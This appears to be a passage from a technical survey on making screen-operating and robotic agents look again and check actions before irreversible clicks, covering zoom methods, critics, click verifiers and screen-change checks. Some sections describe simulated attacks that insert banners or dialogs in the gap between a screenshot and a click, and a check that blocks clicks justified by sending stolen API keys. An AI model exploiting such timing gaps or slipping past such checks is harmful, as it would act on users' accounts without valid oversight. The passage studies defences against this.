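Deciding what is plausible is difficult. If the list comes from the model that misread the label, it may not include the correct reading. AMV-Guard has the same weakness because its filter can discard irrelevant facts but cannot add a relevant one that nobody proposed. A list that is too broad makes almost every click look dangerous. For example, the large circles that Kumar and colleagues drew around each click would often include something destructive. At the costs in the worked example, checking all 50 clicks of a task would cost about $7 and cause nearly five needless stops.

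**Reversible actions.** An agent can often reach the same goal through steps that are easy to undo. It can save an email as a draft, archive a project instead of deleting it, or run a command in a test mode that only lists the files it would remove. Moving the project to the trash lowers the loss from $500 to about a dollar, which affects the rule as much as making the agent 500 times less likely to make the mistake. A robot unsure whether a glass is full can slide it a short way along the table before lifting it.

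An agent can choose a reversible route only if it recognises one. If it misreads "Delete permanently" as "Move to trash", it will wrongly believe the deletion can be undone. A backup that the harness makes before the task starts avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reading the screen, but restoring a backup cannot recall an email or return a payment. Drafts eventually have to be sent, and an error may remain until then, so the agent still needs to check before the final click. A trash folder protects the user only if someone notices the mistake before the folder is emptied. Sometimes the user wants permanent deletion, for example of a customer's personal data, and an archived copy would defeat the purpose.

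## Looking again before acting

A second look is useful only if it could give a different answer when the first reading is wrong. Suppose an agent reads "8 open tasks" as "0 open tasks" because shrinking the screenshot has blurred the middle of the 8. The same model will probably read 0 again from the same image, but an enlarged image might show the missing stroke.

A second look helps more when it is less likely to repeat the first look's error, and Bayes' rule shows how much more. Suppose the first reading has a 95% chance of being right, which is odds of 19 to 1. Agreement from a second look multiplies those odds by the chance of agreement when the first reading is right, divided by the chance of agreement when it is wrong. For a repeat on the same image, those chances might be 99% and 90%. Agreement then raises the probability that the reading is right to only 95.4%, and the repeat catches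 one error in ten. If enlarging the image lowers the 90% to 10%, agreement raises the probability to 99.5%, and the second look catches nine errors in ten. By the cost rule, the enlarged look is then worth making at a ninth of the stakes that would justify the repeat, if both use the same resources.

*UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) compared answering repeatedly from the same screenshot with looking at an enlarged part of it, using ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-Venus-7B, a small open model, hit 50.0% of targets with one answer. With eight answers from the same screenshot, it scored 58.2% on pass@8, which normally counts an example as solved if any of the eight is right. A real agent could not reach that score, because it would have to know which answer to pick. When the model could also look at an enlarged part of the screenshot, it hit 61.8%, so the enlargement supplied information that the eight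 repeats did not.

### Waiting, scrolling, hovering and reading the text

Zooming helps with small print, but other uncertainties, such as whether a page has finished loading, need different checks. The sample code in Anthropic's computer-use guide pauses for half a second after each click, and the model can request a wait of up to 300 seconds. A fixed pause is too short for some pages and wastes time on others. The harness could instead take screenshots until two in a row match, up to a time limit. However, a match only shows that nothing changed between the two screenshots, and the page may still be waiting for a slow server. An animated advert can also prevent a match even after the page has loaded.

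Scrolling shows what lies outside the window, such as a warning below the Delete button or a second project with the same name. Hovering over an unlabelled icon often shows its name. Scrolling also moves the controls, so coordinates from the last screenshot no longer apply, and in some applications scrolling over a number field changes the number. Hovering can open a menu that covers the target. The agent therefore needs a new screenshot after either action.

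The agent may not need an image to read text. If the page's structure contains the open-task count, the agent can read the "8" there, however blurred it looks in the screenshot. The same goes for account numbers and keys. The agent still has to find the right element, since a page may also contain old or hidden values. A scanned invoice or a remote desktop has no such text, so the agent has to zoom in.

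### The zoom tool in a commercial product

In Anthropic's tool, the model requests a zoom by giving the corners of a rectangle, and the harness captures that part of the display at full resolution. Suppose the display measures 3840 by 2160 pixels and the harness sends screenshots of 1280 by 720. A rectangle from (100, 200) to (400, 350) in the screenshot covers 900 by 450 display pixels, which fit into the returned image without shrinking. A checkbox that was 5 pixels wide in the screenshot is now at least 15. But if the display measures only 1280 by 720, the first screenshot already contained every pixel, so zooming adds no detail, though the larger image may be easier for the model to read.

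After zooming in, the model must still give coordinates in the full screenshot. If the zoomed region is centred on (250, 275), a control at its centre is at (250, 275), whatever its coordinates in the enlarged image. A model that gave the enlarged image's coordinates would misclick.

Zoom is on by default in the current version of the tool, from August 2026, but developers had to enable it in the previous version. The model decides when to use it. Anthropic says that Claude zooms when asked about text that isn't legible at the normal size, such as file names in a sidebar, and advises developers to ask about a specific region if it doesn't zoom. But if a blurred 8 looks like a clear 0, the model has no reason to zoom. A developer who wants a zoom before every payment has to ask for it in the instructions or build it into the harness.

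### UI-Zoomer, step by step

UI-Zoomer has a program decide when and where to zoom, based on how much the model's answers disagree. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. The model locates the target eight times, with the temperature at 0.9. Each answer is a box around the target.
2. For each pair of boxes, the program divides the area they share by the total area they cover. It averages this over all pairs and adds the model's average token confidence, which gives a reliability score between 0 and 2.
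3. If the score is above a threshold, the agent clicks the centre of the box that the most other boxes support.
4. Otherwise, the program discards the two boxes furthest from the median position and measures the spread of the other six.
5. It cuts out a square around their average position, enlarges it, and has the model locate the target once more, now with the temperature at zero. It then converts the answer back to full-screen coordinates.

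The size of the square depends on the spread σ, calculated separately for each axis:

σ² = (variance of the box centres) + (average of (box size / 4)²)

For UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the square's side is five times the larger σ, with a minimum of 512 pixels. Suppose the centres of the six boxes have a standard deviation of 120 pixels horizontally and less vertically, and each box is 40 pixels wide. Then the larger σ is √(120² + 10²), or about 120, and the square is about 602 pixels wide. If all six boxes coincide, the formula gives 50 pixels, so the minimum applies.

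Tang and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks, including UI-Vision, which covers 83 desktop applications. The table shows the share of targets hit without and with UI-Zoomer.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision | ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6% → 41.0% | 13.3% → 23.6% | 87.2% → 91.4% |
| GUI-G²-7B | 48.7% → 61.4% | 24.7% → 32.9% | 93.6% → 93.8% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 50.0% → 61.8% | 24.4% → 33.7% | 94.0% → 94.9% |
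| UI-Venus-72B | 59.2% → 67.8% | 30.9% → 40.4% | not reported |

Zooming helped much more on professional software, with its tiny targets, than on the everyday applications of ScreenSpot-v2. Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold and the crop scale for each model and benchmark, so the gains of less than a point may come from the tuning. Tuning is less likely to explain the larger gains. With zoom, UI-Venus-7B did better on ScreenSpot-Pro than the 72-billion-parameter version without it, and nine passes through the small model take about as much computing as one pass through the large one.

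The reliability gate contributed little to the ScreenSpot-Pro result. At the chosen threshold, only 3% of cases (46 of 1,581) skipped the zoom, and 43 of those 46 clicks were right. A lower threshold let 54% of cases skip the zoom, but 29% of their clicks were wrong, and overall accuracy fell to 57.6%. Skipping the zoom also saves little, because the program needs all eight answers to calculate the score. A gate based on the entropy of the coordinate digits, as in the PACE method, would need only one answer. Adapting the crop size made little difference either, since a fixed crop ratio of 0.3 gave 61.4% accuracy.

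The gate matters more on easy screens. When nearly every ScreenSpot-v2 case went through the zoom, the run took about 77% longer and was less accurate than with no zoom. DiMo-GUI, an earlier method that crops repeatedly, lowered accuracy on the same benchmark from 81.8% to 77.2% and lengthened the run from 36 minutes to almost seven hours. Cropping removes context. If the crop leaves out a form's heading, for example, the agent may not be able to tell which form an enlarged Submit button belongs to.

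Most of the failures that Tang and colleagues describe involve a tiny target among similar icons in a dense layout, and those icons still look alike when they are sharper. In the list with "atlas" and "atlas-test", a crop around the two bin icons might cut off the project names the agent needs, which are at the other end of the rows. Like SafeGround, the method tends to miss errors that all the answers agree on. It also fails if the answers cluster so far from the target that the crop leaves it out.

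### Active perception and the next best view

A robot can get a different image by moving its camera. Researchers call this active perception if the robot uses what it has understood so far to decide what to sense next. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, trace the idea back to around 1970. In 1971, Barrow and Popplestone suggested that a machine could resolve an ambiguity by walking round an object, or learn more by prodding it. Bajcsy's 1988 paper defined active perception as a problem of "intelligent data acquisition". The 2016 paper defines an active perceiver as one that has a reason to sense something, then chooses what to sense and works out how, when and where. A robot that always takes the same three photographs doesn't qualify, because what it finds in one photograph doesn't affect how it takes the next.

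Bajcsy and colleagues illustrate the need to look again before acting with a program that recognises knives 90% of the time. That is good for searching a photo collection, but a robot using the same program would act on the wrong object one time in ten. They suggest using the program to propose where a knife might be. The robot can then look more closely, or move to see behind a bowl that hides it.

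Next-best-view planning turns this into a calculation. The robot lists the camera positions it can reach, predicts how much each would reveal, and moves towards the best one. Breyer, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Next-Best-View Planning for Target-Driven Grasping*, built such a planner for an arm with a depth camera on its wrist. It divides a 30-centimetre cube around the target into cells 7.5 millimetres wide and records which of them the camera has seen. For each candidate position *x* on a dome above the target, it traces the camera's lines of sight through the cells until they hit a known surface:

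G(*x*) = Σ over lines of sight *r* · Σ over cells *m* along *r* · I(*m*)

I(*m*) is 1 if the cell is hidden and lies within a box around the target, and 0 otherwise. G therefore measures how much of the hidden part of the target the robot would see from *x*. The arm moves at 5 centimetres a second towards the position with the highest G, and the planner repeats the calculation four times a second using the latest images.

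The table shows results from 400 simulated trials per method, in clutter where the target was hard to see.

| Method | Grasped | Failed grasp | No grasp found | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view only | 79% | 3% | 18% | 1.4 s |
| Move straight to a view from above | 90% | 3% | 7% | 10.0 s |
| Next-best-view planner | 89% | 4% | 7% | 5.9 s |

The planner did about as well as the view from above in a little over half the search time. On a real robot, it succeeded in all 16 attempts across four scenes, compared with 13 for the view from above and 7 for the first view. In simulation, most of the benefit came from finding a grasp where the first view showed none. The share of trials with a failed grasp attempt did not fall. More views made the robot more capable, but these results don't show that it became less likely to act on a mistake.

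### Guessing the hidden part, then checking it

The planner's score gives every hidden cell equal weight. But a robot that has to pour from a mug needs to see the handle, and views of the back of the mug waste time. *Affordance-Driven Next-Best-View Planning for Robotic Grasping* (2023) scores a view by the best grasp that a model predicts from it, and any stable grasp counts. Cui and colleagues' method in *Imagine then Verify* looks for the specific part that the task requires. The robot needs some idea of where the handle is to choose a view that shows it, so it starts with a guess.

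A vision-language model first identifies which object and part the robot needs from the instruction. A second model generates a complete 3D shape from the visible side of the object, and a third marks the points on that shape that probably belong to the handle. The program then fits the generated shape to the measured points. Since several fits may be almost equally good, it keeps the best three. Each fit is a hypothesis about where the handle is, and its weight *w* depends on how well the shape matches the points. The entropy of the weights, H, measures how uncertain the location is.

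Next, the program considers 128 camera positions half a metre from the object, leaves out those the arm can't safely reach, and scores the rest:

score = (expected fall in H) + (expected share of the handle newly seen) − 0.3 × (movement cost)

Suppose the handle is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so H is 0.69. A camera on the left would see 80% of the handle if it is on that side and nothing if it isn't. It would see 40% on average, and the expected fall in H is 0.42, so the score is 0.82 before subtracting the penalty for movement. Another position would show 40% of the handle in either case. The average is the same, but H isn't expected to fall, so the score is only 0.40. The program gives the first position a higher score because the two hypotheses predict different results there, which is also what made another look useful for the blurred digit.

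However, the formula depends only on how much of the handle the camera would see under each hypothesis, not on where the handle would appear. An overhead camera might show at once which side the handle is on, but the formula would rate that view as uninformative if the same amount of the handle would be visible in both cases.

After each move, the program compares the new depth image with the imagined handle. A point on the imagined handle counts as verified if a measurement agrees with it to within 5 millimetres. The robot stops looking once it has verified more than 80% of the imagined handle and H is below 0.1, or after five moves. It then chooses among possible grasps, favouring those near verified points, so the final grasp relies on what the robot has measured and the imagined shape serves mainly to direct the camera.

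Cui and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenes for each of three tasks: holding a mug by its handle, a knife by its handle and scissors by a finger loop. The table gives averages.

| Method | Lifted the object | Also held the right part | Camera moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed view | 31.0% | 22.3% | 0 |
| Imagined shape, no camera moves | 48.7% | 41.7% | 0 |
| Move until a model locates the part | 50.7% | 40.0% | 0.39 |
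| Scan the whole object | 57.7% | 54.0% | 3.87 |
| Full method with one hypothesis | 62.0% | 59.7% | 1.94 |
| Full method with three hypotheses | 72.7% | 66.3% | 1.65 |

The full method beat a complete scan with fewer than half as many moves. Keeping three hypotheses improved success and saved moves. In the 85 scenes where clutter hid at least 60% of the part, it raised success from 48% to 56%. The method in the third row stopped as soon as a model reported finding the part, and it seldom moved the camera. The methods differ in other ways too, but this result is a reason not to end the search based on the report of a model that may be misreading the scene.

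Extra looks helped a robot grasp objects by the part needed to use them, but hardly changed how often it picked them up. In 40 real scenes with mugs and scissors, the robot picked up the object 27 times with a fixed view but held the right part only 7 times. With the full method, which moved the camera about 1.3 times per scene, it picked up the object 28 times and held the right part 25 times.

About a third of the simulated trials still failed. The most common cause was that a grasp on the correct part slipped or became unstable, which a better view may not prevent. In other trials, the imagined shape was wrong, so the camera moved to an unhelpful position.

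### Teaching robot models to move the camera first

These planners use separate programs for looking and grasping. A vision-language-action model learns its movements from demonstrations. In *Look Before You Act*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that such a model did much worse when another program first moved the camera to get a clearer view. The camera is on the robot's wrist, so moving it also moves the arm, and the model then has to start from a position that its training demonstrations did not cover.

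They fixed this by changing the training data. For each recorded demonstration, they restored the original scene and let the camera program move the arm to its chosen viewpoint. They then found the arm position closest to that viewpoint in the early part of the recording, moved the arm there, and replayed the rest. If the task succeeded, they kept the new recording, which shows the model how to continue from the better view. In simulation, 1,736 of 2,000 attempts succeeded. The table shows the success rates of π0.5 before and after this retraining.

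| Test | No camera move | Camera move, no retraining | Camera move and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, usual starting position | 96.8% | 48.0% | 96.6% |
| Simulation, shifted starting position | 46.3% | 11.5% | 72.7% |
| Simulation, target hidden at first | 18.0% | 4.2% | 45.5% |
| Real robot, target partly to severely hidden | 35 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 83 of 90 |

Looking first helped when clutter hid the target or the arm started in an unusual position, but it brought no benefit from the usual starting position, even after retraining. Part of the gain could come from practice with unusual starting positions, so Geng and colleagues trained a version on the same arm positions with an ordinary camera view. On one of the four sets of simulated tasks, that version succeeded 54.6% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a version trained on random views and 78.2% for the full method. The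 informative view therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

In every task, the robot chooses a viewpoint once, before it touches anything, even if its first view was good enough. It doesn't choose another if an object later gets in the way. Random errors of about 10 centimetres in the camera's position cut success on that set of tasks to 42.6%, below the 48.0% for a robot that never moved its camera.

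A robot with its camera on a head that can turn can look again without moving its arm. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with a humanoid robot in *SaPaVe*. Their model has separate outputs for the head and for the arms and hands. They first trained only the head movements, on 200,000 examples that pair an image and an instruction with the correct camera movement. For example, an instruction to fetch a bottle from the bottom cabinet is paired with a downward turn. They then trained the head and arms together. Camera-movement examples are easy to generate in simulation, but recordings of a robot looking and handling objects at the same time are scarce.

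In simulation, the same model averaged 36.2% success with a fixed head camera and 74.8% with a moving one. Fixed cameras on the wrists helped less, bringing the average to 52.3%. The moving camera raised success at picking up and placing objects from 74% to 85% when the target was visible from the start, and from 11% to 72% when it was outside the first view.

On the real robot, SaPaVe succeeded in 85% of trials. GR00T-N1 and π0, two existing models that the researchers had trained to control the head as well, succeeded in 53.8% and 45%. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per task, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Without the first stage of training, SaPaVe's success rate fell to 53.8%, the same as GR00T-N1's. Apparently, being able to turn the head isn't enough unless the model has learned where to look. The robot can't walk, so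 it can see objects it can't reach.

### What a look costs and when to stop

The table compares how much effort each method takes and its rule for stopping. One method, from *A General One-Shot Multimodal Active Perception Framework for Robotic Manipulation* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), predicts a single best viewpoint instead of planning several moves.

| Method | Cost of looking | Stops looking |
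|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's zoom | One more image and model call per zoom | When the model decides |
| UI-Zoomer | Eight answers, usually plus one on the crop | After one crop |
| Breyer and colleagues | 5.9 s of search, 18 updates on average | When a grasp stays good, little remains to see, or 20 s have passed |
| Cui and colleagues | 1.65 camera moves on average | When the part is verified and its location clear, or after five moves |
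| Qin and colleagues | One camera move | After one move |
| Geng and colleagues | One camera path before the task | At the end of the path |
| SaPaVe | Head movements during the task | No separate rule |

On a screen, looking again mainly uses more tokens and takes more time. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 input tokens, and a zoomed image is no larger than a screenshot. Zooming before each of 50 clicks could therefore add as many as 90,000 tokens. It could also make the images worse, because a stricter size limit applies to all images in a request once there are more than 20. A harness that keeps every image may therefore have to shrink each one and lose some of the detail that zooming was meant to show.

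For a robot, the drawback of looking again is mostly the extra movement. In simulated trials by Breyer and colleagues, a complete run took 19.5 seconds on average with the planner and 16.2 with the first view only, but the planner led to ten more successes per hundred runs. Qin and colleagues object that planning several views in turn takes too much time and movement. In a real test of their method, successful grasps rose from 26 of 102 attempts to 40 of 84 after one camera move. More than half of the attempts still failed, and the method does not check whether the new view is good enough.

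Breyer and colleagues use three conditions to decide when a robot should stop looking, and a screen agent could use similar ones. The robot stops when the predicted quality of its best grasp has averaged above 0.9 over the last three seconds, so one frame with an unusually high score doesn't trigger a grasp. It also stops when no available view would reveal much more, or when its time runs out. Requiring a longer period of stability raised the success rate but lengthened the search.

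Thresholds like these need testing, because even one that looks reasonable may never be reached. In *Imagine then Verify*, the robot can stop early only if H falls below 0.1. The published weight formula gives the best of three hypotheses at most 7.4 times the weight of the worst, so its share never exceeds 79% and H stays above 0.66. The simulated robot stopped after 1.65 moves on average, so its program presumably discards or merges hypotheses along the way. A robot programmed from the formulas alone would always use all five moves.

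When either robot reaches its limit on time or moves, it carries out the best grasp it has found, even if it never met the conditions for being sure. This is sensible in a laboratory, where a failed grasp wastes a few seconds. If the action is irreversible, reaching the limit is a reason to stop or ask a person, because looking again has not resolved the doubt.

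## Checking the target between decision and execution

After a model proposes an action, the harness can check it before executing it. For a click, the harness tests whether the element at the coordinates is the one the agent intended, and whether the screen still matches the agent's screenshot. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. An agent may pick the wrong bin icon on a page that never changes, or pick the right one just before a banner that loads late pushes every row down.

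### Marking the click

One way to test a click is to draw it on the screenshot and ask a model whether the mark is in the right place. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes a small verifier model that does this. GUI-Actor first proposes up to 20 points for an instruction. Starting with the likeliest, the program draws a hollow red circle at the point, cuts out a square of 1000 pixels around it, and gives the image and the instruction to the verifier, which answers "True" or "False". The score depends on the probabilities of the two answers:

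score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the program clicks the first point that scores above 0.95. If none does, it clicks the point with the highest score.

The verifier's training set had 730,000 examples. In half of them the circle marked the correct element, and in the rest it marked another element or a random point. The verifier raised the score of the seven-billion-parameter version of GUI-Actor on ScreenSpot-Pro from 40.7% to 44.2%. Most of the gain came from text targets, which rose from 55.8% to 60.7%, while icons, where the agent was weakest, rose only from 16.4% to 17.6%.

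In these tests, the verifier only chose among points and never stopped a click. A harness could use the same score to block a click when no point passes 0.95, but the accuracy gain doesn't show how many wrong points would pass, so it doesn't show how well this would work. Letting the verifier choose the point can also lower accuracy, as it did on scientific software, where GUI-Actor with a newer base model fell from 50.8% to 47.2%.

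The harness should draw the circle on a full-size screenshot, at the coordinates it is about to send to the operating system. If it failed to convert the coordinates, as in the earlier example, a circle drawn on the reduced screenshot would mark Archive and the check would pass, but the click would still delete the project.

### Critics that judge the whole action

A critic is a model that checks where a proposed action would land and whether it makes sense as the next step. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called GUI-Critic-R1 for agents that operate phones. It describes the screen, predicts what the action would do, judges whether the action is correct and suggests a better one if needed. In one example, a user asks the agent to rename an audio file, the agent proposes pressing Delete, and the critic flags the mistake before the file is deleted.

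They trained it on about 11,000 actions, 6,000 of which came with written reasoning. The correct actions came from public recordings of phone use. For the wrong ones, they had an open model attempt the same steps and kept the attempts that broke their rules, after a second model had checked the labels. When they replaced these realistic mistakes with random wrong actions, the critic's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. *GAIA* (2026) similarly criticizes GUI-Actor's verifier for using random click points, which don't resemble the errors that real agents make.

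The table shows how often each critic correctly judged an action.

| Critic | New instructions | New phone apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 54.9% | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 69.2% | 58.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 62.3% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.3% | 64.3% | 65.6% |

Training helped with new instructions but barely helped with new apps, where it added only two correct verdicts out of 114. The commercial models in the table are old, and better critics now exist. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports that a critic of similar design agreed with human annotators on 88.7% of 200 steps, though the steps came from synthetic runs.

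An accuracy of 69% is low for a check on every action. If the critic is equally accurate on right and wrong actions, and 5% of proposed actions are wrong, only about one in ten of its alarms is correct. At the earlier costs of $0.05 per check and $1 per needless stop, the critic is worth using only when a mistake would cost more than about $10. A false alarm costs less if it only makes the agent reconsider.

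Wanyan and colleagues used the critic that way on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 22.4% to 27.6%, a gain of six tasks. The rate stayed at 22.4% with GPT-4o as the critic and fell to 20.3% with the untrained Qwen model, so using a poor critic can be worse than using none. GUI-Critic-R1 receives only the current screenshot and a text record of earlier actions, so it can miss a problem that is visible only across several screenshots.

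In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to websites and desktops with about 310,000 examples. They based the wrong actions in these examples on four kinds of mistake: mistiming or repeating operations, failing to go back from an unexpected screen, stopping too early or too late, and choosing the wrong element. Their critic raised one agent's score on OSWorld from 29.2% to 31.0%. They note that general-purpose models used as critics tend to approve actions too readily, which is the more dangerous bias when an action is irreversible.

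### When the critic believes the agent

A proposed click usually comes with a statement such as "Click Archive". A critic that relies on this statement may approve the click because archiving is the right next step, even if the click's coordinates are on Delete. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that this weakness made existing critics unreliable.

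HIVIG is a critic trained to identify the element under a red cross before judging the agent's action. The agent's statement was hidden in 30% of the training examples so that the critic had to use the image. Training without hiding any statements lowered the agent's success on phone tasks from 51.5% to 47.1%, and removing the cross lowered its success on web tasks from 25.3% to 20.8%.

The table gives average success across web, phone and desktop benchmarks for two agents. Lee and colleagues measured the time per step on 20 web tasks with the Qwen agent.

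| Critic | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 31.0% | 8.2 s |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 36.1% | 32.4% | 14.8 s |
| General 32-billion-parameter model | 41.2% | 32.5% | 37.9 s |
| HIVIG | 50.4% | 38.3% | 17.4 s |

GUI-Critic-R1 slightly helped the weaker agent but made the stronger one worse. HIVIG helped both by checking clicks and giving the agent a running summary of what it has achieved. On the web benchmark, checking actions alone raised Gemini's success rate from 30.5% to 35.1%, the summary alone raised it to 42.9%, and the two together to 45.5%.

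Success rates also measure safety only indirectly, because a critic can raise them by breaking the agent out of a loop without stopping any harmful clicks.

### Judging the target and the reason separately

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu et al.) proposes a check with two channels that use separate evidence. The image channel crops the area around the click and finds the most similar picture in a library of permitted and restricted controls. The text channel finds the closest match to the agent's stated reason in a library of acceptable and dangerous reasons. The harness blocks the click if either match is restricted or dangerous. The check takes about 14 milliseconds.

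One method checks each click before execution, using an image channel and a text channel. It was tested on 260 ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots, each with one correct click and three simulated wrong ones. The image channel alone caught 83.1% of the wrong clicks. Adding the text channel raised this to 87.4% without blocking any more correct clicks. The combination still missed about 98 of the 780 wrong clicks and blocked about 29 of the 260 correct ones. Because the wrong clicks were simulated, they may have been easier to catch than an agent's own mistakes.

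The image channel cannot distinguish controls that look the same. In 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", it caught none of the dangerous clicks. The text channel caught all of them and allowed all the safe ones. However, the reasons given for the dangerous clicks described the harm outright, such as sending stolen API keys, whereas an agent that has misread the screen gives an innocent reason. Suppose an agent means to send a salary statement to one employee but has selected another with a similar name. Both channels allow the click because the "Send" button looks ordinary and the reason is harmless. They also allow it if the agent confuses the identical bin icons for "atlas" and "atlas-test".

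In such cases, the harness has to check what the button will act on. Before a message goes out, it can read the recipient's address from the page and compare it with the one in the user's request. For a deletion, it can read the project name from the same row as the button.

The libraries also need work for each deployment. When Liu and colleagues tested the text method with examples from a different domain, it blocked every safe instruction. Even with suitable examples, the combined check blocked a legitimate "Send" and a move to the trash that the user had requested.

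### The gap between observation and action

Even a correct verdict on a click can be out of date by the time the harness acts on it. The observation-to-action gap is the time between taking the screenshot and carrying out the action, or Δ = T_act − T_obs. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured a mean gap of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The sample is small and a faster model would have a shorter gap, but pages can change in a fraction of a second.

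In an example from *Atomicity for Agents*, an agent opens the Forbes home page. While it is deciding to click a link, an ordinary advertisement loads and covers part of the area around the link. The agent clicks the coordinates it chose, hits the advertisement and ends up on another site. A person would usually notice the change and wait. *NaturalGAIA* (2025) reports the same problem with pop-ups on phones.

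*Atomicity for Agents* tests agents on DynWeb, a new set of nine purpose-built pages, and on five real websites. In five of the 14 cases, the layout changes while the agent is deciding. In seven, a value changes, such as a ticket price that rises from $500 to $700 after the user has set a limit of $600. In the other two, a one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) expires.

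All ten open-source agents in the test failed on some of the 14 cases, and seven failed on all of them. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, select elements by reference instead of by coordinates, and they handled all five layout changes correctly. If the element a reference points to disappears, the action usually fails without hitting anything else. But the three failed on all nine remaining cases, where a value changed or something expired. Midscene read the page's structure but clicked by coordinates, and it failed on every case.

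In these tests, the agents rarely noticed a change that mattered. The failure rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because the purpose-built pages are timed to change while the agent is deciding.

### Comparing the screen before the click

The harness can look for changes just before it acts. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* combines three checks, which together add less than a tenth of a second:

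- The target-region check compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click in the old and new screenshots. It uses structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, and stops the action if the result is below 0.92.
- The whole-screen check looks at everything outside that square. It stops the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably in brightness.
- The window-list check asks the operating system which windows are open. It stops the action if a new one has a word such as "warning" or "alert" in its title.

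Attackers can also exploit the gap between decision and execution, and tests of these checks simulated such attacks. In 180 trials, a banner, a dialog or another window appeared after the agent's screenshot. The three checks together stopped the action every time, but each check alone missed some of the changes. The target-region check caught 75, because it misses anything that appears elsewhere. The whole-screen check caught 135 and missed the 45 windows that appeared over the target, inside the square it ignores. The window-list check detected the dialogs but not the banners or the windows that had already been open but hidden.

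In another 45 trials, the page changed what a button did without changing how it looked. The checks stopped one action, and they were triggered by an unrelated animation.

The checks can also miss small visible changes. The whole-screen threshold is about 4,100 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 display, but changing $500 to $700 affects only one digit, perhaps 160 pixels. The target-region check would probably miss the change too, even with the price right next to the button. Structural similarity is an average over many small windows, and only about 2% of them would include the digit. Even if similarity fell to zero in all of those, the average would still be about 0.98. The harness could use a much tighter crop around the price, but it would first need a way to identify the price as important.

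The checks raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a 50-click task would average nearly five needless stops.

### Watching the page structure

On a web page, the harness can get a record of changes directly from the browser. In the method from *Atomicity for Agents*, the browser starts a log when the agent observes the page. The log records added, removed, and resized elements, as well as changed text and attributes. Just before acting, the harness reads the log. If the log is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

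The researchers added this check to an OpenAI sample agent that had failed on all 14 cases. With the check, the agent ran each case ten times and never failed. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates had made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

This test favoured the check, because every page changed in a way that mattered and stopping was always the safe choice. On ordinary sites, harmless changes such as a new advertisement also cancel the action. If a banner changes every five seconds and the agent takes 6.5 seconds to decide, the check will block every click. A more selective check could look only at the target, anything covering it, and the values the decision depends on, such as the price, but someone has to specify those values correctly.

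Changes outside the browser, such as desktop notifications, don't appear in the log, and about 0.13 seconds still pass between reading the log and clicking. If a relevant change happens at a random moment once a minute, the chance that it falls within a 6.51-second gap is about 11%, compared with 0.2% for a 0.13-second gap. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes that browsers close the remaining gap by accepting an action together with a condition, such as "click Buy only if the price is still $500", then checking the condition and performing the action in a single step.

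The harness should run a slow critic first and compare the screen last, checking it against the screenshot the critic judged. If it compares the screen first, the page has several more seconds to change before the click. In tests by Lee and colleagues, adding GUI-Critic-R1 lengthened each step by 6.6 seconds, about as long as the average gap measured on OSWorld.

### When checks share their errors

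A second check is valuable only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checks catches 80% of wrong clicks, and the harness stops if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second check misses everything the first one missed, 20% still get through, exactly as with one check. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × chance that the second also misses those errors

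If a deletion has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $500, the expected loss is $25. A check that catches 80% of errors reduces this to $5. A second, independent check with the same catch rate reduces it to $1, but one that misses the same errors as the first leaves it at $5 and still takes time.

A drawback of independent checks is that together they stop more correct clicks. If each check wrongly stops 10% of correct clicks, two independent checks stop 19% in total, while two checks that always raise the same false alarms stop only 10%.

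Checks can share errors if they use the same blurred screenshot, trust the same statement from the agent, or come from related models. For example, the main version of GUI-Actor and its verifier both derive from Qwen2-VL, the verifier through UI-TARS-2B. This doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes, but in the *ConClick* results, when several models missed a target, they often chose the same wrong element.

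Two critics may also lack the same knowledge. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) examined 65 wrong judgements by a critic that scores the steps of recorded runs. In 41.5% of them, the critic didn't know how the application worked. For example, it expected the agent to open the password manager when the task required the cookie settings. Another 23.1% were misreadings or misjudged interactions, such as mistaking a later date for an earlier one. In 18.5%, the critic overlooked a condition in the instruction. A sharper screenshot would help only with some of the misreadings.

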